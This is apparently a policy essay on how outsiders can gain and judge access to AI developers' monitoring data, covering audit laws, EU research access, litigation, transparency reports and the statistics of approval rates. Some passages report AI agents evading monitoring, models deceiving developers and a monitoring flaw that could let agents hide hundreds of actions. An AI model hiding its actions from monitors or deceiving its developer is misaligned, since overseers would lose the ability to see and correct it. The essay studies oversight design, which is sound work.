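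Suppose a licensed organisation finds that a developer's bioweapon monitors don't run on one of the developer's platforms. It keeps its licence if it reports the gap with a workable remedy, even if the developer does nothing, but if it omits the gap to please the developer, it risks losing its licence and with it its whole business. That risk could offset some of the pressure on an auditor whose client pays it. Fathom (2026), which has long promoted this model, argues that competing organisations that can lose their licences will also improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

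The threat of revocation has weaknesses, however. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient organisation might work for years before anyone had grounds to revoke its licence. The standard is also vague, because mitigation is acceptable under the bill if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An organisation that expects AI to cure major diseases could accept a great deal of risk under that definition. The rule may also encourage organisations to list every conceivable weakness in their reports, so that they can later say they warned the developer about the one that mattered.

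The developer would also still choose among the licensed organisations. The licence limits how lenient a checker can be, but a developer could still look for the most lenient one that qualifies. The bill partly recognises this risk. It would require organisations to report their funding and audit their own staff's independence, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the market as a whole was independent of the AI industry. An annual report could expose a pattern of developers leaving strict organisations, if the office can find out why they left.

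### Which records the auditor can demand

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to everything "reasonably necessary" to check compliance. Auditors mostly check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, so what they need depends on what the developer promised in it. If the developer promised that a person would review every serious bioweapon alert within a day, the auditor needs the alerts and the review times. If it promised only to "monitor for misuse", the auditor has a weaker case for seeing any particular alert.

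A developer therefore has an incentive to write vague promises. SB 315 limits this by requiring frameworks to cover ten subjects, including how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which seems hard to do properly without sampling some monitoring data.

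The audit covers only catastrophic risks, which SB 315 defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's decision not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar to the police would fall outside the audit, despite the terrible consequences. An audit could find that a developer had fully complied with the law without revealing anything about how its staff handle threats from individual users.

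SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but its definition could leave out an event like the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. Under that definition, the government would learn of trouble much earlier but would also receive more reports about minor incidents.

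Once an Illinois auditor has access, the developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. These restrictions would protect users' conversations as well as trade secrets. They could also make a report less accurate, because an auditor who can't take notes may have to write parts of it from memory.

The audit provisions don't designate anyone to settle disagreements about what is "reasonably necessary". The auditor has to describe the information it reviewed, which could reveal a gap, but only to a reader who knows what was missing. AB 1405 handles this better because it requires a registered auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, and anything within the scope of the audit that it didn't assess. But this rule applies to audits of compliance with California law, and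 the report goes to the client, who doesn't have to publish it.

### What happens after a bad report

Under SB 315, the developer publishes the audit report and can first redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the audit provisions don't clearly entitle them to more. If an auditor's most serious finding were a weakness in a monitor, the developer might redact it, and the officials responsible for enforcement might learn only that something sensitive had been removed.

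Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. The publicity from an Illinois penalty could still matter, but a company that expected an embarrassing audit might prefer to pay the fine than have the audit done.

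The FRONTIER Act would create stronger consequences, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge an order in court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

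These are substantial powers, but under the July version the Secretary could use them only when danger was imminent. Most problems in monitoring data look less dramatic. For example, an evaluator might find that reviewers close alerts too quickly, or that a monitor misses conversations in some languages. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push developers to close such gaps earlier. Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She had not yet released the full text.

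The July version would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in areas such as third-party audits, and Trahan's office named Illinois's SB 315 as one of its targets. If passed, that version could replace the country's only compulsory audit before the first one had taken place. The November revision would instead preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

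Congress may not pass either version soon. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the new members take over, has to start again. The reporter Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could then push for stronger safeguards instead of accepting the compromises in the current bill.

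### Researchers' access to social media data

Another EU law already lets a public authority decide which outsiders may study a company's internal data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't cover AI developers as such, but its procedure would suit a body that decides who may see monitoring data:

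1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision.
2. The coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the work and can keep the data secure. The data must also be necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk in the EU.
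3. If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it.
5. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

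The platform can raise the same secrecy objections as AI developers, but it doesn't rule on them. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, by contrast, OpenAI decides on requests for more access.

The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, because researchers can't request a dataset they don't know exists. AI developers could publish a similar list of the kinds of alerts, transcripts and review decisions they keep, and how long they keep them, without revealing anybody's conversations.

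The rules provide for a public portal with an overview of the requests that coordinators send to platforms. Rejected applications have no comparable entry, so nobody can work out an approval rate from the portal alone. A reader would also need the number of applications, withdrawals and refusals, preferably with the reasons.

Legal rights to data also depend on enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate part of Article 40 protects. The fine came more than two years after the largest platforms first had to comply with the Act. A body investigating an AI agent's attack on another company can't wait that long, though someone studying how a platform affects elections may be able to.

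### Courts and subpoenas

A court can order a developer to hand over records that no evaluator has obtained. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers asked for 120 million conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that concerned the publishers' work.

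In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The court accepted that conversations without copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence, because they help show how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

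The publishers thus obtained a large sample that the developer couldn't filter for relevance, which an oversight body would also want, though for a different purpose. The order also weakens the argument that privacy always rules out such access. The judges relied on the sample's reduced size, the removal of identifying details, and an existing court order that limits who can see the conversations and what they can do with them. An oversight body could adopt all three safeguards.

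Litigation is still a poor substitute for regular oversight. The order came almost two years after the lawsuit. The publishers' lawyers and experts can use the conversations only for the case, so if one of them noticed that OpenAI had ignored a threat of violence, they couldn't simply publish that finding. The case also affected users' privacy. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete, and the general obligation lasted until late September. Such an order preserves evidence, but it also means that a company keeps private material long after its customers thought it was gone.

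Congress can compel records without a lawsuit. Democrats will gain control of subpoenas in both chambers on 3 January 2027, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects many of their promises to investigate technology companies. A committee can move faster than a court and can call executives to explain the documents in public. But it usually investigates after a scandal, and members choose their targets partly for political reasons. Courts and committees are both unlikely to find problems that nobody has complained about yet.

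### Should checking be compulsory?

Critics of mandatory checks worry that developers will do only what the law demands. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that an organisation assessed to satisfy a legal requirement is more likely to do the minimum. This can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. For example, an engineer preparing for a compliance audit might answer only the auditor's questions, and not mention a worrying transcript that they might have raised with an evaluator they regarded as a colleague.

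Gujarat's audits partly support this view. Making audits compulsory gave the auditors work but no reason to be honest. SB 315 could have a similar result, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and no engineers return to repeat the measurements.

But this is mainly an argument about how to design a mandate. Gujarat's audits became much more accurate under the experiment's new rules, although the duty to be audited stayed the same. Siegel-Singh also suggests that evaluators share their work so that others can judge its quality. Auditors have more reason to be thorough if they expect competitors to read their methods. SB 315's redacted reports would allow some of this sharing, depending on how much developers remove.

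Voluntary checks can also become minimal. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Apollo received less access than OpenAI promised in September, which gives some support to her concern, and Apollo had no legal right to more.

A voluntary system works worst when a developer has something serious to hide, because that developer can refuse to sign or renew an agreement and blame staff shortages or security. The developers that keep inviting evaluators will then tend to be those with less to fear, and their good reports may make the whole industry look safer than it is. Only a legal duty to grant access that applies to every large developer can prevent this.

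A legal minimum can also affect what developers offer voluntarily. A company might respond to SB 315 by replacing an ambitious embedded evaluation with a cheaper compliance audit and telling the public that it has met the law. This is a real risk, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the Illinois law and so had some influence over the minimum. But developers would still have reasons to invite evaluators after 2028, such as better safety research and a good reputation.

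The best arrangement is probably a compulsory minimum with room for voluntary work beyond it. The law is better suited to guaranteeing a random sample of records, a published account of any refusals, and an authority that can settle disputes, because these matter most when the developer doesn't want to cooperate. Open-ended research into why a model behaves badly depends more on engineers' willingness to help, which a statute can't easily compel. No such minimum will apply in the United States before 2028, so evaluators there will have to rely on voluntary access until then.

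## What can approval and rejection rates show by themselves?

As long as access to AI monitoring data is voluntary, a published count of who asked for it and what they got would help the public keep track. But readers will turn that count into a percentage, which can badly mislead them.

In 2024 people sent OpenAI 1,633,986 requests for access to their own data. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 534 denials, so the company granted 99.97 per cent of the requests at least in part. Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* reports that a secret American surveillance court approved the same percentage of the government's applications between 1979 and 2012. Critics took the court's figure as evidence that its judges approved whatever the government sent them. OpenAI's figure is no cause for alarm, because people usually have a right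 to their own data and only the refusals need explaining.

### Three boards with the same approval rate

Take a board that decides who may read users' conversations with a chatbot. Under its own rules, each request is either sound or deficient, meaning that the board should refuse or narrow it. Its approval rate depends on three quantities:

- *d* is the share of requests that are deficient.
- *m* is the miss rate, the share of deficient requests that the board approves unchanged.
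- *f* is the share of sound requests that the board refuses.

The board catches a share 1 − *m* of the deficient requests, so its correct refusals make up *d*(1 − *m*) of all requests. Its mistaken refusals make up (1 − *d*)*f*. The approval rate *a* is whatever remains:

*a* = 1 − [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

Here *a* covers only requests that the board approves unchanged. If the board narrows a request before granting it, that request counts as a refusal.

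Very different boards can have the same *a*. Each of these three receives 1,000 requests and approves 980:

| Board | Deficient requests received | Deficient requests refused | Sound requests refused | Deficient requests approved | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Lax | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 | 90% |
| Confused | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

The strict board makes no mistakes. The lax board approves 180 requests that it should have refused, which is more than one in six of its approvals. The confused board refuses the same number of requests as each of the other two, but it refuses the wrong ones. An outsider who knows only that each board approved 98 per cent of requests can't tell them apart, because the formula has three unknowns and the outsider has one number.

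The approval rate becomes more useful if somebody learns *d* from another source. A board can't have caught more deficient requests than it refused in total, so *d*(1 − *m*) is at most 1 − *a*, and therefore:

*m* ≥ 1 − (1 − *a*)/*d*

Suppose a board refuses only 20 of 1,000 requests, and an investigation later finds that at least 100 were deficient. The board must have missed at least 80 per cent of the deficient requests. A high approval rate can therefore be strong evidence against a board once outsiders know how many requests were deficient. A lower rate doesn't show that a board reviewed requests well, because all its refusals might have been mistakes.

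### Why applicants drop weak requests

The share of deficient requests also depends on the board, because applicants respond to how it behaves. Clarke uses this point to defend the surveillance court against charges of rubber-stamping that rely on the approval rate alone. An application takes time, and a refusal embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again, so if they can predict the result, they won't file requests they expect to lose.

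In an ordinary lawsuit, two sides that can both predict the result have a reason to settle, so the cases that reach a judge tend to be uncertain ones. Only the government appears before the surveillance court, so it has nobody to settle with. It can get a warrant only by applying for one, so it files the strong requests and drops the weak ones. Before the government files a final application, the court's staff also tell it how a judge is inclined to rule. Clarke thinks this preview is especially important. Without it, government lawyers would probably file some requests with an 80 or 90 per cent chance of success and lose a few.

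Clarke tests the idea on other proceedings in which the judge or official hears only one side. In the year to September 2008, American federal courts approved 760 of 763 requests for search warrants that let the police delay telling the person concerned. Connecticut's courts approved 90 per cent of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases, and the US patent office approved 92 per cent of requests to re-examine a patent. High approval rates are evidently common where nobody argues the other side. But Clarke accepts that somebody could call these proceedings rubber stamps too, and the comparison can't show whether they are.

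His argument removes a reason to suspect a board but doesn't give a reason to trust it. Applicants learn which boards are lenient as well as which are strict. A rational applicant files a deficient request if *m* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *B* is the benefit of approval and *C* is the cost of applying, so the request is worth filing when *m* is high but not when it is low.

A simple invented model shows the effect. Let the share of deficient requests be one fifth of the miss rate, so that *d* = 0.2*m*, and let the board never refuse a sound request. The approval rate is then 1 − 0.2*m*(1 − *m*):

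| Miss rate | Deficient share of requests | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 2% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 95% |
| 90% | 18% | 98.2% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% |

A board that misses a tenth of the deficient requests has the same approval rate as one that misses nine tenths. If a useless board gradually became a perfect one, its approval rate would fall from 100 to 95 per cent and then rise back to 100. A journalist who saw only the second half of this improvement would think the board was becoming more lenient.

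Applicants select their requests more carefully when applying is burdensome and the rules are clear, the two conditions Clarke sets out. A new board for AI monitoring data might meet neither. Academics and police officers would not yet know what it accepts, and filling in an online form might take only ten minutes. The board should therefore expect a fair number of bad requests in its first year. If no requests are refused, changed or withdrawn that year, outsiders have more reason to worry than they would about the same record in its tenth year.

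A refusal quota would make boards refuse sound requests without ensuring that they catch deficient ones. If the rules required a board to refuse at least 10 per cent of requests, the strict board in the first table would have to refuse 80 sound requests along with its 20 deficient ones. A lazy board could meet the quota by picking 100 requests at random. It would then catch about two of the 20 deficient requests and refuse about 98 sound ones, yet its published approval rate of 90 per cent would make it look tough. Applicants could also help a board meet the quota by filing requests they don't need.

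### What small numbers can rule out

AI oversight bodies will probably handle only dozens of requests a year at first, and chance has a large effect on percentages calculated from so few cases. If a board has refused none of 40 requests, its true refusal rate may still be well above zero.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a small trial finds no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an exact upper limit for this case. If the true rate of an event is π, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − π)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of π at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

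π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 40 requests without a refusal, the upper bound on the refusal rate is about 7 per cent. A board that refuses 7 requests in every 100 would have about a one in twenty chance of refusing none of 40. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples above 30, called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n*, or 7.5 per cent here.

These calculations assume that each request has the same chance of refusal and that one decision doesn't affect another. Real requests often violate both. If 30 of the 40 requests came from one research group that repeatedly asked for the same kind of data, the board in effect made far fewer than 40 separate decisions, and the true bound is looser.

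Even an exact refusal rate would not reveal the miss rate. For that, somebody has to know which requests were deficient.

### The logic of seeded requests

A seeded request is a deliberately deficient request submitted to test reviewers without their knowledge. For example, an invented researcher might ask for six months of named users' conversations for a project that needs only monthly totals. The tester knows the request is deficient, so every approval is a miss. The test therefore measures *m* directly, regardless of how many bad requests real applicants send.

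The same formula gives the upper bound when the board catches all the seeded requests. A slightly longer calculation covers the case where it misses one:

| Seeded requests | 95% upper bound on the miss rate if the board catches all | If it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

So a board that catches 20 out of 20 may still miss as many as one deficient request in seven. Carter and Woolson mention a related warning by Louis (1981) that finding no false negatives in a small study of a diagnostic test can make people unreasonably optimistic about the test.

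Detecting a very bad board takes far fewer tests than proving that a board is very good. If a board approves everything, one seeded deficient request will expose it. A board that misses 90 per cent of deficient requests has only a 1 per cent chance of catching two out of two. Even a board that misses half would catch five out of five only about 3 per cent of the time. Being small is therefore not a good reason for an oversight body to run no tests.

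The bounds hold only for requests like the seeded ones. If the tester plants crude errors, such as a missing signature, the result is weak evidence of whether reviewers would catch a well-written application with a false purpose. Twenty copies of the same error amount to roughly one test of whether reviewers know that error. The tests also have to reach reviewers in proportion to their normal workload, or one careless reviewer might never receive any. If reviewers can recognize the tests, they may be careful only with those.

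Seeded requests can also make the ordinary approval rate informative. If testers submit sound requests as well as deficient ones, they can estimate both *m* and *f*. Rearranging the formula then gives the share of real requests that were deficient:

*d* = (1 − *a* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*)

For the lax board, tests would show *m* near 0.9 and *f* near zero. With an approval rate of 98 per cent, *d* is 0.02/0.1, or 20 per cent, so about 180 deficient requests got through. For the strict board, *m* is zero, so *d* is 2 per cent and no deficient requests got through. In practice the estimate of *d* would be rough, especially if *m* is close to one, because a small error in *m* then changes *d* greatly. The calculation fails for a board that approves everything, because there are no refusals from which to estimate *d*.

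### What else helps to interpret the rate

An oversight body can learn a good deal about its decisions without running any tests, starting with a count of the changes its questions produce. In one three-month period in 2013, about a quarter of the matters before the surveillance court changed substantively after it raised questions, according to a letter from its presiding judge that Clarke quotes. This suggests that the court was reading the applications. But a count of changes needs a description of what changed, because correcting a date is very different from cutting a request from 10,000 conversations to 200. Experienced applicants may also ask for more than they need so that the reviewer has something to cut.

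An approval rate can be misleadingly high if it leaves out withdrawn requests. If 100 people apply, 15 withdraw after hearing the board's objections and the board grants the other 85, it has approved 100 per cent of the requests it decided but only 85 per cent of those it received. Readers need both percentages. The board should also record whether an applicant withdrew after its questions or for an unrelated reason, such as a cancelled project.

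Assigning requests to reviewers at random shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. If two reviewers each receive 200 requests this way, and one approves 198 while the other approves 160, they must be applying different standards, because chance alone would hardly ever divide the bad requests so unevenly. The comparison doesn't show which reviewer is right. It also can't detect a fault they share, since two equally careless reviewers would have similar rates.

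A blind second review can help estimate how many deficient requests the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer decides the same requests without knowing the first reviewer's decisions, and a third person settles any disagreements. In an invented sample of 500 requests, the first reviewer correctly identifies 12 as deficient, and the second identifies 15, including 9 of the same ones. The first reviewer caught 9 of the second's 15, which suggests a miss rate of 40 per cent. The estimated total is 12 × 15/9, or 20 deficient requests. Together the reviewers found 18, so they probably both missed about two.

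That estimate assumes the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both trust any application from a famous university, they will miss the same requests, and the true miss rate will be higher than the estimate. A second reviewer from a different organisation reduces this risk.

Audits after access has begun can reveal problems that weren't visible on the request form. An auditor can take a random sample of approved requests and compare each one with the access log. For example, a researcher approved to study financial scams may have opened unrelated conversations. The board should know how often this happens, even if the reviewer who approved the request wasn't careless.

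Appeals are a poor substitute for such audits. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11 per cent of appeals therefore succeeded, which shows that some bans were wrong. It doesn't show how many of the other banned users had a good case, because those who appeal are not a random sample. Appeals about access to monitoring data would be even more one-sided. Applicants know when they are refused and can complain, but users whose conversations have been read usually don't know that anyone requested access. Appeals would therefore uncover sound requests that the board refused, but rarely deficient ones that it approved.

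### Developers' figures on government requests

AI developers already publish figures on government requests for monitoring data. They report twice a year how often they disclosed information about users to police forces and other government agencies that asked for it. The developers decide these requests themselves, without an independent body, but the figures are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

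Non-content requests seek details such as a user's name, email address or payment information. Content requests seek the conversations themselves, usually with a search warrant. Emergency requests concern a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI has published figures for the second half of 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic for the second half of 2025:

| Developer and period | Kind of request | Received | Data disclosed | Share |
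|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 | 75% |
| | Content | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 | 65% |
| | Content | 75 | 62 | 83% |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| | Content | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | — |

These rates do not show that Anthropic protects its users' details better than OpenAI, or that OpenAI became stricter between 2024 and 2025. The agencies may have sent the two companies very different requests. OpenAI's disclosure rate for non-content requests fell by ten percentage points, but the earlier period had only 57 requests, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. Anthropic's 100 per cent disclosure rate for content is based on two requests, and by Carter and Woolson's formula it is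 compatible with a true non-disclosure rate of up to 78 per cent.

The reports also don't separate the reasons for non-disclosure. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to 78 non-content requests. It may have refused them as invalid, but in some cases the agency may have withdrawn the request, the account may not have existed, or the case may still have been open on 31 December. Anthropic says it challenges or rejects requests that are overly broad, vague or otherwise legally deficient, but doesn't say how many. It also encourages agencies to ask its customers directly where possible, so some of the 13 non-content requests for which it disclosed nothing may have gone to customers instead.

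OpenAI disclosed data in only one of ten emergency cases, and whether that was right depends on who made the other nine requests and why. If they came from impostors or concerned no real emergency, OpenAI did well, but if some came from officers trying to prevent a shooting, the figure is alarming. Impostors are a real possibility. Cybernews' *Reddit defied US and German attempts to unmask users* reports that Reddit, a discussion site, rejected 34 fraudulent requests from people posing as government agencies in the first half of 2026. That number includes only the impostors Reddit caught, so the share it missed is unknown.

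OpenAI publishes its standard for disclosing user data. Under its January 2026 policy, it does so only in response to valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency. An auditor with the requests and replies could apply this standard to a random sample and estimate how often OpenAI wrongly discloses data and how often it wrongly refuses, but the public can't because it has only the totals.

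OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 non-content, 146 content and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. Non-content requests almost tripled in six months. As request volumes grow, the percentages will become less sensitive to chance, but they won't show why the company withheld data.

Outsiders can't calculate even a crude rate for national security requests, because the American government requires companies to report them separately in broad ranges. OpenAI gives 0–249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic, which reports after a one-year delay, gives 0–99 for 2024. A company that received no requests would publish the same range as one that received dozens.

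Reddit's report is more informative because it describes several individual cases. The company disclosed data in 906 of 1,306 standard legal requests, or 69 per cent, and gave no general breakdown of the rest. According to Cybernews, it challenged four grand jury subpoenas for information about users who had posted about American immigration enforcement, and it refused an informal request from a German prosecutor who wanted to identify an activist. Reddit chose these cases itself, and they reflect well on it. But readers can still judge whether its reasons in each were good, which they can't do with a percentage.

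### When the oversight body makes the requests

When an evaluator asks a developer for records, a high grant rate is usually a good sign. The useful counts are how many requests the developer granted in full, narrowed, delayed or refused.

A table of approvals and rejections should also record delays, because access granted late can have the same effect as a refusal. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR waited nine days for OpenAI to offer a broader set of transcripts. A table of final outcomes alone would list this as one approval, although a report published during the wait would have been based on far fewer records.

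The grant rate also rises when an evaluator stops asking for what it expects the developer to refuse. METR acknowledges this kind of pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR writes that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and led it to set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions.

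Evaluators could show what they wanted but didn't request by listing everything they want before negotiations begin. The final report could then compare that list with what they formally requested and what they received. For example, if an evaluator wanted 30 items, requested 12 and received all 12, its approval rate would be 100% even though it received only 40% of what it thought it needed.

No AI oversight body appears to publish regular figures on requests in either direction. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. It marks 12 as partnerships with a developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, either alone or together with Qwen models. The list does not include counts of requests or refusals.

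Individual reports contain some of the information needed to calculate a grant rate. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version of the model and its raw reasoning traces. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR mentions that Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions and let it read five passages that the public could not. A reader would also need the number of requests that each developer declined.

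Under some agreements, even careful readers can't count approvals and rejections. In the four-company pilot, METR let any company leave silently until that company approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left, readers would presumably have seen the same four names. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

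METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. If the summary showed no redactions, readers therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had made none or many. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

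An evaluator that can read the redacted material can judge the redactions on the public's behalf. Anthropic gave METR the complete version of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) assessed the company's redaction decisions against four criteria. Such an assessment is more informative than a count of redactions, because a single redaction could remove a trivial name or the main evidence for a conclusion.

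OpenAI's embedded assessments should produce more requests to count, including requests for attestations and requests to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo has to send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI. This gives OpenAI more control, but it should also leave a dated record of each request and reply. Apollo should report both the attestations OpenAI grants and those it declines, because two refusals out of three requests mean something different from two out of fifty. Transluce's promised account of its requests and OpenAI's answers would come closest to a complete record.

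A single percentage is a bad way to summarise a few dozen requests. If an evaluator investigating an incident makes 40 requests for documents and the developer refuses only the one about the model that caused it, the grant rate is 97.5 per cent, but the evaluator may be unable to answer its main question. With so few requests, the evaluator can list every refusal and describe each one briefly without revealing secrets.

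### A table to publish

The sample table below covers six months and uses invented figures. Every request that was open at the start or arrived during the period has exactly one outcome, so withdrawn and unanswered requests are counted too. The approval rates exclude withdrawn requests, requests still open and requests for records that didn't exist. The ordinary totals exclude seeded test requests, and a body should publish the results of those only after the tests have finished. It may also have to delay publishing some reasons for refusal or state them in general terms, for example to avoid exposing a police investigation.

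| Entry | Requests decided by the body | Requests made by the body to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start | 14 | 3 |
| New requests | 412 | 46 |
| Granted as submitted | 318 | 29 |
| Granted after changes | 41: 25 for fewer records, 16 for less personal detail | 8: 5 for fewer records, 3 for on-site reading only |
| Refused | 12: 7 for an overly broad purpose, 3 for weak security, 2 for undisclosed funding | 3: 2 for intellectual property, 1 for security |
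| Withdrawn after questions or objections | 22 | 2 |
| Withdrawn for other reasons | 5 | 0 |
| Records did not exist | 9 | 1 |
| Open at the end | 19 | 6 |
| Approval rate without changed requests | 318 of 371 (85.7%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Approval rate with changed requests | 359 of 371 (96.8%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Time to a complete answer | Median 9 days, longest 61 | Median 12 days, longest 74 |
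| Seeded deficient requests | 60 sent, 3 approved unchanged: miss rate 5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 12% | — |
| Blind second review | 80 requests, 6 different decisions | — |
| Later audit | 50 approvals checked against the access log, 2 cases of use beyond the permission | 100 random records checked against what the developer supplied, 94 found |
| Effect of refusals | 1 applicant appealed, and the body upheld its decision | 1 question that the body could not answer, described in its report |

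## What do the records of surveillance courts and ethics boards show?

The United States Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may monitor or search people it suspects of working for a foreign power, and it usually hears only the government's side. According to official counts, in 2025 the court approved every final application for electronic surveillance that the government filed, but granted only 61 per cent of the government's proposed applications without changes. Officials have counted the court's decisions since 1979, and investigators have examined some of the applications it approved, so its record is a good test of what can be learned from an approval rate.

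### How the court got its nickname

The court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications from 1979 to 2012, an approval rate of 99.97 per cent, according to the Justice Department's yearly reports to Congress. It refused none in 2013. That June, newspapers revealed that the court had authorised the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and critics cited how rarely it refused applications as proof that it was a rubber stamp.

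The presiding judge, Walton (2013), answered in two letters to senators. He pointed out that the Justice Department counted only final applications, so its figures left out those that the government had dropped after learning that a judge would not approve them. His letters describe what usually happens before the final version:

1. The government submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision, except in emergencies.
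2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it against the law, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of any weaknesses for the judge.
3. The judge on duty that week decides provisionally whether to approve the application, impose conditions, ask for more information or hold a hearing.
4. The staff lawyer tells the government, which can change the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it.

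The court had only just begun to count the effects of this process. From July to September 2013, it counted substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters. Walton left out typing errors, but he admitted that it could be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

Commentators disagreed about what the figure meant. Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, overstated it by writing that the court "bounces" a quarter of applications, since Walton's count includes applications approved after the government only added information. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told the technology magazine CIO that the data was practically useless without a better sense of what the court was objecting to.

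Texas Public Radio (2013) raised a different concern, that the court might seem to work too closely with government lawyers because its staff could meet them two or three times a week. Walton's full sentence says the meetings could also be as infrequent as once or twice a month. The concern is still reasonable, because an applicant who is told what is wrong with a weak application may return with a more modest request or only a better-written one, and both count as changes in Walton's figure.

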